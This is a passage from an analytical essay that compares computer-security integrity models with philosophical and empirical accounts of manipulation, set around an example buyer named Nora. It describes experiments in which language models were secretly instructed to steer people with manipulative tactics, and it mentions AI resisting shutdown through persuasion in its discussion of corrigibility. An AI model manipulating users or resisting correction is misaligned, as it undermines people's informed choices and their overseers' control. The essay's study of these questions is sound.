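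An assistant that stayed silent whatever it found would have no such influence, but it would be useless. An assistant that tells her only some of what it knows has to choose what to include. If it knows five good points about the car and five bad ones, it can make her more or less keen to buy by choosing which to mention, without saying anything false.

### Biba's looser policies, applied to Nora

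Biba's strict policy would forbid Nora to listen, which here has the same effect as noninterference. His low-water mark policy lowers a reader's level to match what it reads. Under that policy, reading an anonymous forum post at breakfast would stop her from forming a trusted belief for the rest of the day, even about a dent she can see. Programs under this policy could recover by restarting, but people have no equivalent.

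A less strict version would label each belief separately, with the trust level of its least trusted source. Nora knows her date of birth because her parents told her, and she knows the rules of the road from a book by someone she has never met. After a few years of ordinary life, almost all her beliefs would be labeled untrusted. The labels would be accurate in a sense, but they would no longer distinguish what she learned from an encyclopedia from what she learned from a con man. The same problem, called "label creep," made run-time guards too restrictive for most programs.

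Under the ring policy, Nora may read anything and believe what she likes, and the system relies on her to process it correctly. If she does, no speaker can manipulate her, so the policy assumes the problem is already solved. The investors who sold Emulex followed a similar policy. Schneier adds that the people who lost the most had preprogrammed sell orders, so part of the damage came from software that acted on the price without checking it.

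Another way out is to change the second premise and call the assistant trusted. Its messages then become trusted input, which noninterference does not restrict, so the policy allows its lies along with its good advice. This protects Nora only if the assistant deserves the label. She could trust it only on particular subjects, much as Biba's compartments separate logistics from budgets. But she would still have to decide which speakers to trust on which subjects, and that decision is itself a belief that speakers can influence.

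Biba's rules would make it hard for an AI system to get a high integrity level. A language model learns from web text that almost anyone could have written. Under the low-water-mark policy, its level could be no higher than that of the least trusted page in its training data.

### Comparing with an AI that does nothing

The nearest proposal in AI alignment is in Max Harms's essay *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). Harms wanted a formula for corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI helps people correct it or shut it down. The formula had to penalize manipulation, because an AI that talks people out of pressing the off switch is no more correctable than one that disables the switch.

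Harms measures a person's power by how far her actions bring about what she values. He imagines a queen whose servants read her body language and always bring her favourite food, whatever she orders. She gets what she wants, but by his measure she has no power, because her orders have no effect. An AI's "empowerment" of a person is how much more power she has than she would if the AI did nothing.

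An AI that maximised empowerment alone would have no reason to avoid brainwashing, and Harms points out that it would rewrite someone's values if that increased her power. He therefore multiplied by a second factor:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\; P(V \mid \pi_0)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's policy, meaning its whole way of behaving, and $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing. $P(V \mid \pi)$ gives the probabilities of the values the person might hold if the AI follows $\pi$. The function $\text{sim}$ equals 1 when the probabilities under $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

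This resembles a looser form of noninterference. Noninterference compares every possible input with every other, while Harms compares the AI's actual behaviour with one fixed alternative and penalizes small differences only slightly. This factor also protects only the person's values, not her other beliefs.

Suppose Nora has a 30% chance of becoming a vegetarian if the AI does nothing. Either an honest discussion of moral philosophy or a month of skilful propaganda would raise this to 50%. One simple measure of similarity is the overlap between the probabilities, which is $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$ in both cases, so the similarity factor penalises the discussion as much as the propaganda.

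Harms saw this problem. He wrote that his measure discourages the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy, and that he used it because he knew of nothing better. He also noted that it might lead an AI to brainwash people into unlearning changes it had caused. He has since added a warning at the top of the essay that the formalism is critically flawed, so it is best read as a first attempt.

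A commenter on the essay raised a further difficulty. Suppose a propagandist would change Nora's values if the AI did nothing. An AI that protected her would lose points for making her values differ from the comparison case. In the extreme, the formula could reward the AI for manipulating her on the propagandist's behalf. Harms agreed that his version was inadequate and suggested comparing over a very short time, as if the AI had frozen for one minute. The AI could then build her a fortress against the propagandist, at her request, without much penalty. But because the comparison restarts each minute, her values could still end up far from what they would have been had the AI never acted.

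Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, thinks Harms understated how bad the stopgap is. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he objects that even plain facts can change what a person wants. If so, the formula would penalise an AI for answering ordinary questions.

Harms replied in the comments that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI may tell him that the store is closed, which changes his plan to go there. It should not tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much he cares about pigs, unless it has to counteract some other pressure on him. He gave the example of driving home and learning that an accident had closed the road. He took a detour but still wanted to get home.

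Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated the point, and edited his essay to say so. He still doubted the stopgap would help in his own work, because the distinction between plans and terminal values is abstract and he had no good idea how to give a brain-like AI a goal that depends on it.

Harms's reply does allow a lot of ordinary conversation, but it also takes most beliefs out of the protected state. If the AI lies to someone that the store is closed, their terminal values stay the same, and the similarity factor stays at 1. Only the empowerment factor can penalize the lie, because their actions now serve their values less well. The boundary between beliefs and values is less clear in the pig example. If someone has always cared about animal suffering and learns from a true story how much pigs suffer, whether her values have changed depends on how finely one describes them.

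### Where a mind differs from a labelled store

An operating system can refuse any write that breaks Biba's rules, but the human mind has no known equivalent checkpoint. Nora can decide to distrust a salesman, but she can't keep his claims out of her memory until she approves them. The claims she remembers also don't keep a reliable label of their source, since people often remember a claim and forget who made it.

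Computer security also starts from a state that somebody has certified. The dose program starts with the right weight and the right formula, and integrity rules keep them that way. Nora has no such starting point, because she got most of her beliefs from other people, including some who were wrong and perhaps a few who were lying. If she labels all her current beliefs as trusted, the rules protect her mistakes along with her knowledge. If a cult member did this, the rules would protect the cult's teachings from the friend who was trying to get her out.

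Then there is the way beliefs depend on one another. A programmer can let a web page write to one variable and trace which others it affects. Suppose Nora thinks the asking price is fair with probability 0.1 if the car has crashed and 0.7 if it hasn't. While she thinks a crash 20% likely, her probability that the price is fair is

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.58$$

If she accepts a report of a crash, it falls to 0.1. Her opinion of the seller and her trust in the friend who recommended him probably fall too. So permission to influence her belief about the crash is also permission to influence many other beliefs that nobody has listed.

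Nora's desires depend on her beliefs too. Byrnes describes beliefs and desires as entangled, and Nora may stop wanting the car once she learns about the crash. He also argues that the ordinary idea of manipulation relies on a mistaken picture of free will. When Bob deceives someone about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will and no further, as if nothing had caused Bob to want it. Integrity labels similarly trace data only as far as its source. This is harmless for a computer, because the designer only cares which account the data came from. But a person's will has causes too, including everything anyone has ever told her.

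Not everyone accepts Byrnes's diagnosis. One commenter described deception, without mentioning free will, as saying false or partial things that predictably give a listener wrong beliefs, which she then acts on in a way that serves the speaker. That seems to describe the clear cases well, but it helps less with a speaker who tells Nora only true things and changes what she wants.

A commenter on Schneier's blog post *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (2026) had similar doubts about the analogy, remarking that "the computer-brain metaphor is doing a lot of unpaid labor".

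### Protecting the way beliefs change

One repair is to change the first premise so that the trusted state is Nora's way of revising her beliefs, rather than the beliefs themselves. A web browser similarly displays any page but doesn't let a page rewrite the browser itself. In the notation above, messages may change $P$ in any way, provided that $U$ stays the same.

Noninterference for $U$ permits testimony, argument and news, which is a big improvement. It forbids drugging Nora, or keeping her awake for a week until she agrees. Unfortunately, it also forbids teaching her statistics, because a good course changes how she responds to evidence. Noninterference for $P$ ruled out a warning about brakes in the same way, because the warning changed $P$.

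The boundary between $P$ and $U$ is also hard to draw. Nora's opinion of the assistant's honesty determines how she responds to its reports, so one might count it as part of $U$. But she ought to be able to change this opinion, like any other, when she catches the assistant in a lie. If it belongs to $P$ instead, as it does for someone who revises every belief by Bayes' rule, then $U$ is just Bayes' rule and no message ever alters it. Every lie that a trusting listener believes would then pass the test.

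A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed a better-developed standard, which comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. His reflection principle concerns a person's attitude to her own future opinions:

$$P_t\big(A \mid P_{t+1}(A) = x\big) = x$$

If Nora learned only that she would give $A$ a probability of $x$ tomorrow, she should give it $x$ today, treating her future self as better informed. This principle has well-known exceptions. For example, Nora shouldn't become less sure of what she had for lunch because she expects to forget it, or adopt in advance the opinions she will hold when drunk or after someone has gaslit her. The commenter calls a way of revising opinions legitimate if it respects the principle and illegitimate otherwise.

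The assistant that searches accident records satisfies the principle. Nora expects to end up 100% sure of a crash with probability 0.18 and about 2.4% sure with probability 0.82, which averages to the 20% she believes now. Suppose instead that a salesman is so skilful that everyone leaves his office only 5% sure of a crash, whatever the car's history. If Nora knows this, she knows today that she will be at 5% after the visit, but she is still at 20% because she has no reason to think the visit will tell her anything about the car. The salesman violates the principle, and she has good reason to stay away.

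This separates useful influence from useless influence, whereas noninterference forbids both. The commenter doesn't claim to have explained what makes a revision legitimate, and expects the full answer to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" was probably a more helpful word than "not manipulating", but he didn't think it had an exact definition either.

The principle also depends only on what Nora expects. Suppose a dealer pays the assistant to keep quiet about crashes, without Nora knowing. She still thinks it would report a real crash nine times in ten, so when it says nothing, she lowers her probability of a crash from 20% to 2.4%, just as she would with an honest assistant. By her own standards, the revision is legitimate.

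## Accepting influence that passes through a person's own reasoning

Suppose the assistant tells Nora that the car's front tyres are worn on only one side, which can mean the suspension is bent. She looks at the tyres, remembers that her brother's car did the same after he hit a kerb, and decides a crash is more likely than she had thought. The assistant has changed her belief, but few people would call this manipulation, because she checked the claim and drew the conclusion herself.

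This suggests a rule that counts an influence on a person's beliefs as endorsed if it reaches those beliefs only through her own reasoning. Her reasoning then plays the role of certified procedures in Clark and Wilson's model, which are the only parts of a system that may turn untrusted input into trusted data.

### Influence that must go through a middle party

Under integrity levels like Biba's, permission to influence is transitive, so if A may influence B and B may influence C, then A may influence C directly. The rule for Nora needs an intransitive policy, in which A may influence C only through B. Haigh and Young published a definition for such policies in 1987, and John Rushby refined it in 1992. It is called intransitive noninterference.

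In the hospital, let A be the author of a web page, B a pharmacist who reviews the page and sets the dose, and C the dose. The policy allows A to influence B and B to influence C, but does not allow A to influence C directly. Goguen and Meseguer's original test deletes everything A does and requires the dose to stay the same. Under this test, nothing the pharmacist learned from the page could affect the dose, so her review would be pointless.

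Haigh and Young's procedure deletes fewer actions. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2013) describes it as keeping only the actions that could belong to a permitted chain of effects ending at C. The procedure works backwards from the last action with a list of parties that can still reach C, which at first contains only C. If whoever performed an action may influence someone on the list, the procedure keeps the action and adds that party to the list. Otherwise it deletes the action.

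| What happens, in order | Left by the original deletion | Left by Haigh and Young's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| edit, review | review | edit, review |
| review, edit | review | review |
| edit, review, edit | review | edit, review |
| edit | nothing | nothing |

If $\alpha$ is the full sequence of actions and $\text{ipurge}_C(\alpha)$ is what this deletion leaves, the requirement is

$$\text{obs}_C(\alpha) = \text{obs}_C(\text{ipurge}_C(\alpha))$$

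where $\text{obs}_C$ is the dose at the end. An edit may change the dose if a review follows it. An edit made after the last review must have no effect.

In Nora's case, the assistant corresponds to the web author, her reasoning to the pharmacist, and her belief to the dose. The definition guarantees only that the assistant's influence on her belief passes through her reasoning. Engineers who use such policies choose a middle component simple enough to verify, such as an encryption device, and Eggert and colleagues treat that verification as a separate part of the security argument. Nobody has verified Nora's reasoning, and if the assistant lies about the tyres and she believes the lie after thinking it over, the definition still permits that influence.

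### Van der Meyden's objection

In *What, Indeed, Is Intransitive Noninterference?* (2007), Ron van der Meyden argued that Haigh and Young's definition allows influence that it should block. His example has two secret sources, each with its own gatekeeper. In an integrity version, a garage sends an engine report to Nora's mechanic, and a lender sends a loan offer to her friend who works in a bank. The mechanic and the friend each read their own document and give Nora an opinion. The definition would allow Nora to end up keen on the car if the garage sent its document first, and doubtful if the lender did.

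Every action here belongs to a permitted chain, so the procedure deletes nothing and the two sequences remain different. The definition therefore allows them to have different results. But the mechanic and the friend couldn't work out which document went out first even by pooling what they know, so the order has influenced Nora without passing through either of them.

In van der Meyden's repair, a record $K_u$ of the most that party $u$ may know grows with each action. If $\alpha$ has happened and someone then performs action $a$,

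$$K_u(\alpha a) = \begin{cases} K_u(\alpha) & \text{if that person may not influence } u \\ \big(K_u(\alpha),\, K_{\text{actor}}(\alpha),\, a\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$u$'s observations may depend only on this record. When the mechanic gives his opinion, Nora's record takes in his, which contains the garage's report and nothing about the lender. Her final record is therefore the same in both orders, so her opinion of the car must be the same too.

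This version, called TA-security, still has a gap that matters for beliefs, because it lets a middle party pass on anything it was permitted to know, including things it never noticed. Eggert and colleagues describe a system in which the gatekeeper's own observations never change, but its action reveals to the recipient what the secret source did. The human equivalent is a cue that affects Nora's decision without her noticing. A stricter definition, TO-security, lets a party pass on only what it has actually observed, which is much closer to the idea of influence through reasoning. Eggert and colleagues give fast algorithms for checking Haigh and Young's definition and TA-security, but they show that no algorithm can decide TO-security for every finite-state system.

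### Critch's boundaries

All these definitions assume that somebody has already drawn the boxes and arrows. Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, tried to define the box around a living thing in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the state of the world at time $t$ into four parts:

- $V_t$, the interior of the living thing (he calls it the viscera)
- $P_t$, its perceptions, the part of its boundary that mainly the environment controls
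- $A_t$, its actions, the part of its boundary that mainly the interior controls
- $E_t$, the environment, which is everything else

Influence is supposed to enter through perceptions and leave through actions. Critch calls any inward influence that gets around the perceptions infiltration, and measures it as

$$\text{Infil} = \text{Agg}_t \; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

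Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much the present environment helps to predict the person's next interior and actions for someone who already knows her present interior, actions and perceptions. $\text{Agg}$ combines the values over time, for example by averaging them.

Suppose a shop's screen flashes a slogan on half of Nora's visits, too briefly for her to notice. She buys something on 60% of the visits with the slogan and 50% of those without. If her perceptions are only the things she notices, and the visits are otherwise the same, the infiltration is about 0.007 bits per visit, compared with 1 bit if the slogan alone determined whether she bought. This value is tiny even though the slogan adds one sale for every ten visits on which it appears. If her perceptions are whatever reaches her retina, the slogan is itself a perception and the infiltration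 is zero. If a swindler talks to her openly for an hour, the infiltration is zero under either definition.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a simplified account of Critch's idea, defines a boundary violation as infiltration. A commenter objected that it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can hijack you only through the channels you know about. This objection seems decisive for beliefs, because speech and writing reach a listener through those channels.

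Critch also allows some crossings of the boundary. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex does this in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating and lets Bailey decide to open up, Alex crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. In this model, an organism's decision rule gives the probabilities of its next interior and actions, given its present interior, actions and perceptions.

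In the human version, Nora may invite a friend to talk her out of buying the car. But Critch's decision rule only describes what the organism does, and he points out that its accuracy doesn't measure how well the organism decides. If Nora tends to believe anyone who sounds confident, that tendency is part of her rule, and a confident swindler acts in accordance with it. Critch adds that a living thing's decisions must not wreck the rule's future accuracy, but a swindle that leaves Nora just as gullible as before also meets that condition.

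Scott Garrabrant, whose theory of agents Critch compares with his own, doubted that a boundary divides neatly into actions and perceptions, because both sides or neither may control some parts of it. Critch suggested calculating which side controls each feature more. That would be awkward in a conversation, where two people can jointly produce one person's action, as when a salesman leads Nora to ask about the warranty.

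### The dispute over Markov blankets

Critch describes his boundary as an approximate Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a model, the inside, from the rest. Once you know the values of those variables, learning about the inside doesn't help you predict the outside.

In November 2023, Abram Demski objected in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that a blanket can't follow something that moves, an argument he credited to Sam Eisenstat. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates this with a grasshopper that hops left or right depending on what it senses, in a model with one variable for each small region of space and time. Any fixed set of regions either includes empty air on the side where the grasshopper didn't land or leaves out part of the grasshopper. The modeller could use a variable that stands for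 the grasshopper wherever it goes, but then she has already found the grasshopper and doesn't need the blanket.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that a blanket can be any random variable, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin wherever the skin is, and need not be a fixed set of regions. Demski accepted that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model, and he changed the post's title to make an exception for "non-causal" blankets.

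Demski withdrew nothing else. He said Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" with the reply but thought it raised further questions. Demski added that Critch wants a boundary with inputs and outputs, which are causal notions, and that a blanket with no connection to a causal model may not provide them. Three other alignment researchers had said they disagreed with the criticism from the start. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature on neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy theory confuses a statistical tool with a physical boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Demski's concession doesn't affect that separate objection.

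Wentworth's reply probably fixes the mathematics, but it doesn't determine which variables are Nora's perceptions, and the verdict on the hidden slogan depended entirely on that.

### Bypassing reason

Many philosophers instead hold that persuasion engages a person's capacity to reason, while manipulation bypasses or subverts it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, takes this approach and defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny.

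Misrepresentation is on the list because lies are obviously a problem, but including it changes the rule. Nora can reason perfectly well from a false report, so a liar circumvents her reasoning only if "reasoning" means reasoning from adequate information. The rule then depends on the quality of the information she receives as well as on whether the influence passes through her reasoning.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, adapts the philosophical debate about manipulation to language agents, AI systems that act by producing text. Its account of manipulation includes three alternative conditions: the agent bypassed the human's rational deliberation, the human adopted a faulty mental state, or the human was under pressure, facing a penalty from the agent for not complying. Only the first is strictly a bypass of reasoning. Someone who gives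 in to a threat, for example, may have weighed the consequences carefully.

European law uses some of the same ideas. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided. This must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines of 4 February 2025 exclude ordinary persuasion from the ban, including appeals to emotion, provided that it is transparent and respects the person's autonomy.

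A slogan flashed to sell Nora a chocolate bar would therefore use a listed technique but probably still be lawful under this article, because the harm is too small. The harm condition makes sense for a law with heavy fines, but it means the article can't serve as a definition of manipulation.

### Scoring the method separately from the result

Akbulut and colleagues consider it harmful to bypass people's reason even when this doesn't change their minds, so they measured bypassing and changes of mind separately. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investment and health supplements.

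Each participant gave an opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave the opinion again. About a third read flip cards with arguments for one side. The others talked to the model for at least five exchanges, and the model had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. For half of these, the instruction also told the model to use particular manipulative cues. For the other half it told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive. Participants then had chances to act on their opinions, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. (The petitions, charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.)

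To score the method, a second language model read each of Gemini's replies in the policy studies and looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make the person doubt their own perception. To score the result, the researchers counted how many people had moved. These are the policy figures for participants who started on the opposite side from the one the cards or the model argued for:

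| Condition | Replies with at least one cue | Participants who switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| Flip cards | – | 31% |
| Model given a side to argue | 8.8% | 46% |
| Model also told to use cues | 30.3% | 49% |

The model used cues more than three times as often when told to manipulate, but the difference between 46% and 49% was not statistically significant. Results varied a good deal by subject. In the investment studies, the model told to use cues was better at strengthening views that people already held. In the health studies, the model without that instruction was worse than the flip cards at strengthening existing views.

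Individual cues weren't consistently associated with success either. People changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it maligned some group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of tests, and the direction of causation is unclear, since a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

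I'd be cautious about the cue counts. The study reports that the second model agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear cases, but with human raters on only 57.3% of a harder set. Experts who relabelled a few of the hard cases barely agreed with the model (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and agreed with lay raters slightly less than chance. So when a cue isn't obvious, people who have read the same definitions can't reliably tell whether it is there.

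### Four cases

The hidden slogan is the easiest case for the rule. Nora can't weigh a slogan she never noticed, so its influence didn't pass through her reasoning, and most people would call it manipulative. The result is the same under TO-security if her observations include only what she notices.

A navigation app is a harder case. Nora has used one for years and turns left when it tells her to, without thinking. It changes her belief about the best way home without involving her reasoning at that moment, but hardly anyone would say that it manipulates her. One could reply that she reasoned earlier, when she decided to trust the app, but that doesn't satisfy the formal version of the rule. Her decision came before the instruction, as in the "review, edit" row of the hospital table, so the instruction must have no effect. Counting each unthinking left turn as a small act of reasoning would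 fix this, but then habitual trust in a con man would count too, and the rule would no longer exclude much.

Now suppose Nora's father says, with a heavy sigh, that she promised to drive him to the hospital on Thursdays, that she has missed three in a row, and that he can't afford the taxis. All of this is true and gives her a good reason to buy a car, but he also means to make her feel awful. Guilt in proportion to what she did may be how she recognises the reason, while guilt out of proportion may lead her to buy the car in place of the reason. The philosopher Robert Noggle's idea that manipulation induces faulty mental states fits this well, but applying it requires deciding how much guilt she should feel for missing three Thursdays. The definition of a guilt appeal in the Gemini study avoids this problem by counting any attempt to make someone feel they acted wrongly, whether or not they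 did.

Finally, a seller gives Nora a valid argument from premises she accepts. He says that thieves rarely steal this car model and that insurers charge less for cars that are rarely stolen, so it will be cheap to insure. He doesn't mention that it is expensive to repair. Her reasoning has correctly handled everything it received, so the rule endorses the influence. None of the eight cues covers this omission either. In the Gemini study the flip cards were one-sided by design, which makes one-sidedness part of the baseline. Participants in the policy studies didn't seem troubled by the AI model's one-sidedness. They rated it 3.70 out of 5 for being balanced and objective when it was only given a side to argue, and 3.50 when it was also instructed to use cues. Whether omissions should count against a speaker is a question for a rule about truth.

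### Gorin's objection

Moti Gorin argued against the bypass view in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014). In his best-known counterexample, James wants Jacques dead. He knows that Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. James gives him good arguments that God does not exist. Jacques follows and accepts them, falls into despair and kills himself. Gorin thinks that James manipulated Jacques, even though James offered only rational arguments and Jacques assessed them rationally.

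A defender of the rule can deny that this is manipulation. On this view, James does something monstrous by honest means, and we call it manipulation because the death horrifies us. This reply has some merit. A politician might argue soundly for a flood barrier only because it polls well, when he would have argued against it if the polls had gone the other way. Like James, he uses good reasons for a purpose of his own, but calling him a manipulator seems much less natural.

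Another reply is that James did bypass part of Jacques's reasoning, because he hid his purpose and Jacques could not take it into account. But the quality of the arguments about God doesn't depend on who makes them or why. Knowing the purpose might have made Jacques warier of acting on his despair, which is a reason to care about hidden aims, but not a reason to think that he came to his new belief about God improperly.

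We could also look for a faulty mental state, most obviously Jacques's belief that life without God isn't worth living. But James exploited that belief without having given it to him, and calling it faulty means judging a view about the meaning of life that Jacques may have held after long reflection.

Gorin's own proposal focuses on the speaker rather than the listener. Roughly, he thinks a manipulator influences people by a process that deliberately fails to track reasons. James chose his arguments because they would lead to Jacques's death, and it was incidental that they were good. Michael Klenk similarly describes manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see their reasons.

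On this proposal, the politician may be a manipulator after all, and James certainly is. But the evidence is hard to get, because the judgment depends on what James would have said if a bad argument had been more likely to work. A record of what he did say can't show that, just as one run of the dose program couldn't show whether the web page controlled the dose. A judge that scores replies one at a time, as in the Gemini study, would find nothing wrong with any of James's arguments.

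## Accepting influence that the person would approve

Nobody asked Jacques whether he wanted James to influence him. A rule could instead count an influence on a person's beliefs as endorsed if that person approves of it. Nobody else would then have to define good reasoning or decide how guilty Nora should feel about missing three Thursdays.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contains something like this rule. It describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs", and manipulation as influencing someone who isn't fully aware of the influence or doesn't fully understand it. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

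"Approve" can mean several things. Suppose Nora buys things on impulse, and her assistant talks her out of buying a car. She may notice what it is doing and let it carry on. Last week, she may have asked it to do this. She may only be glad about it a month later. Or she may never form an opinion, although she would have approved if she had known all the facts.

### Awareness

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how she makes them. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, and also from coercion, since people who give in to a threat know about it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats covertness as a matter of degree, defined as how far a person is unaware of the way an AI system is trying to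 change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Nora can't consent to an influence she doesn't know about, and she may fail to resist it.

But a person can notice an influence without approving of it. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* rejects the view that manipulation is always hidden. When Nora's father sighs about the taxis, she knows what he is doing and feels awful anyway. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) also doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what they are. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) divides influence into rational persuasion, which uses reason, evidence and sound argument, and covert manipulation. The father's sigh fits neither category, since it is open but offers little argument.

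Covertness is also too broad a criterion. Carroll and colleagues suggest that many AI systems may already be covert, simply because people don't understand how they work. That would include the navigation app that correctly sends Nora left. A weaker test, requiring only that she know what a system is for, would allow an advert whose jingle influences her in ways she doesn't notice, because she knows that adverts are for selling things.

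Researchers can't easily measure awareness by asking people, either. Both the people and the system's designers may be wrong about what the system is doing, and asking people whether they noticed something can prompt them to say they did.

### Telling people about the influence

If awareness let people accept or reject an influence, telling them about it should change how much it moves them. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested a simple disclosure in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). About 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by an average of just under 10 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant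 difference to this effect, though nearly 95% of the people who saw one believed it.

That is not necessarily a failure of the readers. Knowing that an AI wrote an argument does not reveal any flaws in it, and the arguments they read may not have had any.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, disclosed much more. They had 488 people seek advice from an AI agent with a hidden instruction to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions for someone who asked about managing money. Each person sent seven to ten messages. For 238 of them, a notice after the agent's third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic, including the earlier ones. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might influence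 the reader, and gave the hidden aim behind it.

| Average result | No disclosures (250 people) | Disclosures (238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the agent's objective, on a 0–100 scale | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence, on a 0–100 scale | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Agreement that the agent had good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Agreement that the advice was biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The disclosures cut the shift by 78%, to 3.3 points (standard error about 1.5), which is only just distinguishable from zero. But every agent in the experiment was manipulative, so the result can't show whether the disclosures helped people reject bad influence in particular or made them ignore all advice, which would have produced the same drop. The disclosures also combined the warning, the tactics and the hidden aim, so the experiment doesn't show which of them reduced the shift.

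The disclosures worked because the agent in effect reported its own tactics. Before each reply, it had to plan which tactic to use, if any, and the interface took its tags from that plan, which a real listener wouldn't have. Smith and colleagues had tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, but two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance), and an AI classifier barely agreed with either of them (0.01 to 0.11).

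Earlier studies that Smith and colleagues cite were less encouraging. Some people who learned that advice was biased gave it too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Others recognised manipulation but behaved no differently. Even in the new experiment, people's intention to act on the advice fell by less than their opinion of the agent's ethics. Only 4.6% of the messages they sent challenged the agent's motives, and about 40% went along without pushback.

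### Agreeing beforehand

Nora might tell her assistant on Monday to talk her out of any car she falls for before Friday. She approves the influence before it happens, which is the right order from a security point of view, because a program's designer also decides which exceptions to allow before the untrusted data arrives. One commenter on Byrnes's essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* thinks consent can turn manipulation into something else, such as guidance, therapy or life coaching.

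Another commenter doubted that this is as clear as it sounds. A person who agrees to therapy predicts, from what she knows of the therapist, that she will later find the changes beneficial, but she doesn't accept in advance whatever the therapist might do. Plenty of people agree to coaching or therapy and end up feeling manipulated, even if we leave out organisations that most of us would call cults.

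The scope of the agreement matters a great deal. If Nora tells the assistant to do whatever works, she is relying entirely on its judgement, much as Biba's ring policy relies on the program. If she asks it to remind her what her last three impulse purchases cost, she has given up very little. But she can't limit her consent to one particular argument, because she would have to hear it before agreeing, and by then it would already have affected her.

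Prior consent can't be necessary for every influence, since a stranger should be able to warn Nora that her brakes are smoking without asking first. A third commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed requiring consent only for changes to preferences, and just honesty for predictions and facts. He would probably agree to be made to enjoy salads more than he now enjoys burgers, but he would want to be asked. That seems reasonable to ask of a machine that can directly adjust tastes. But conversation rarely works that way, and a friend who cooks Nora a good salad may change her tastes without either of them planning it.

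Nora may also agree for bad reasons. *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay on trust in AI, discusses how people could come to have good reason to accept a claim because an AI made it, rather than accepting it because the AI is superhumanly persuasive. Nora might give the same permission in both cases.

### Approval afterwards

Waiting to see whether Nora is glad is not a valid test because, as Byrnes notes in a footnote, a brainwashed person is by definition happy to have been brainwashed. Another participant in the discussion gives the example of heroin, which many people have never taken partly because they know they would enjoy it and want more.

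In the dose program, approval after the fact would look like this:

```
dose = first_number_in(web_text)
approved = "yes" in web_text
if not approved:
    dose = 5 * weight_kg
```

Whoever writes the web page supplies both the dose and the approval for it. For example, a page containing "700 yes" sets the dose to 700 mg.

Later approval has some value. Many adults are glad that somebody made them learn to read, and a former cult member may be grateful to the friend whose arguments she once refused to hear. But new recruits to the cult are also grateful to whoever recruited them, so we can't use gratitude to distinguish the friend from the recruiter.

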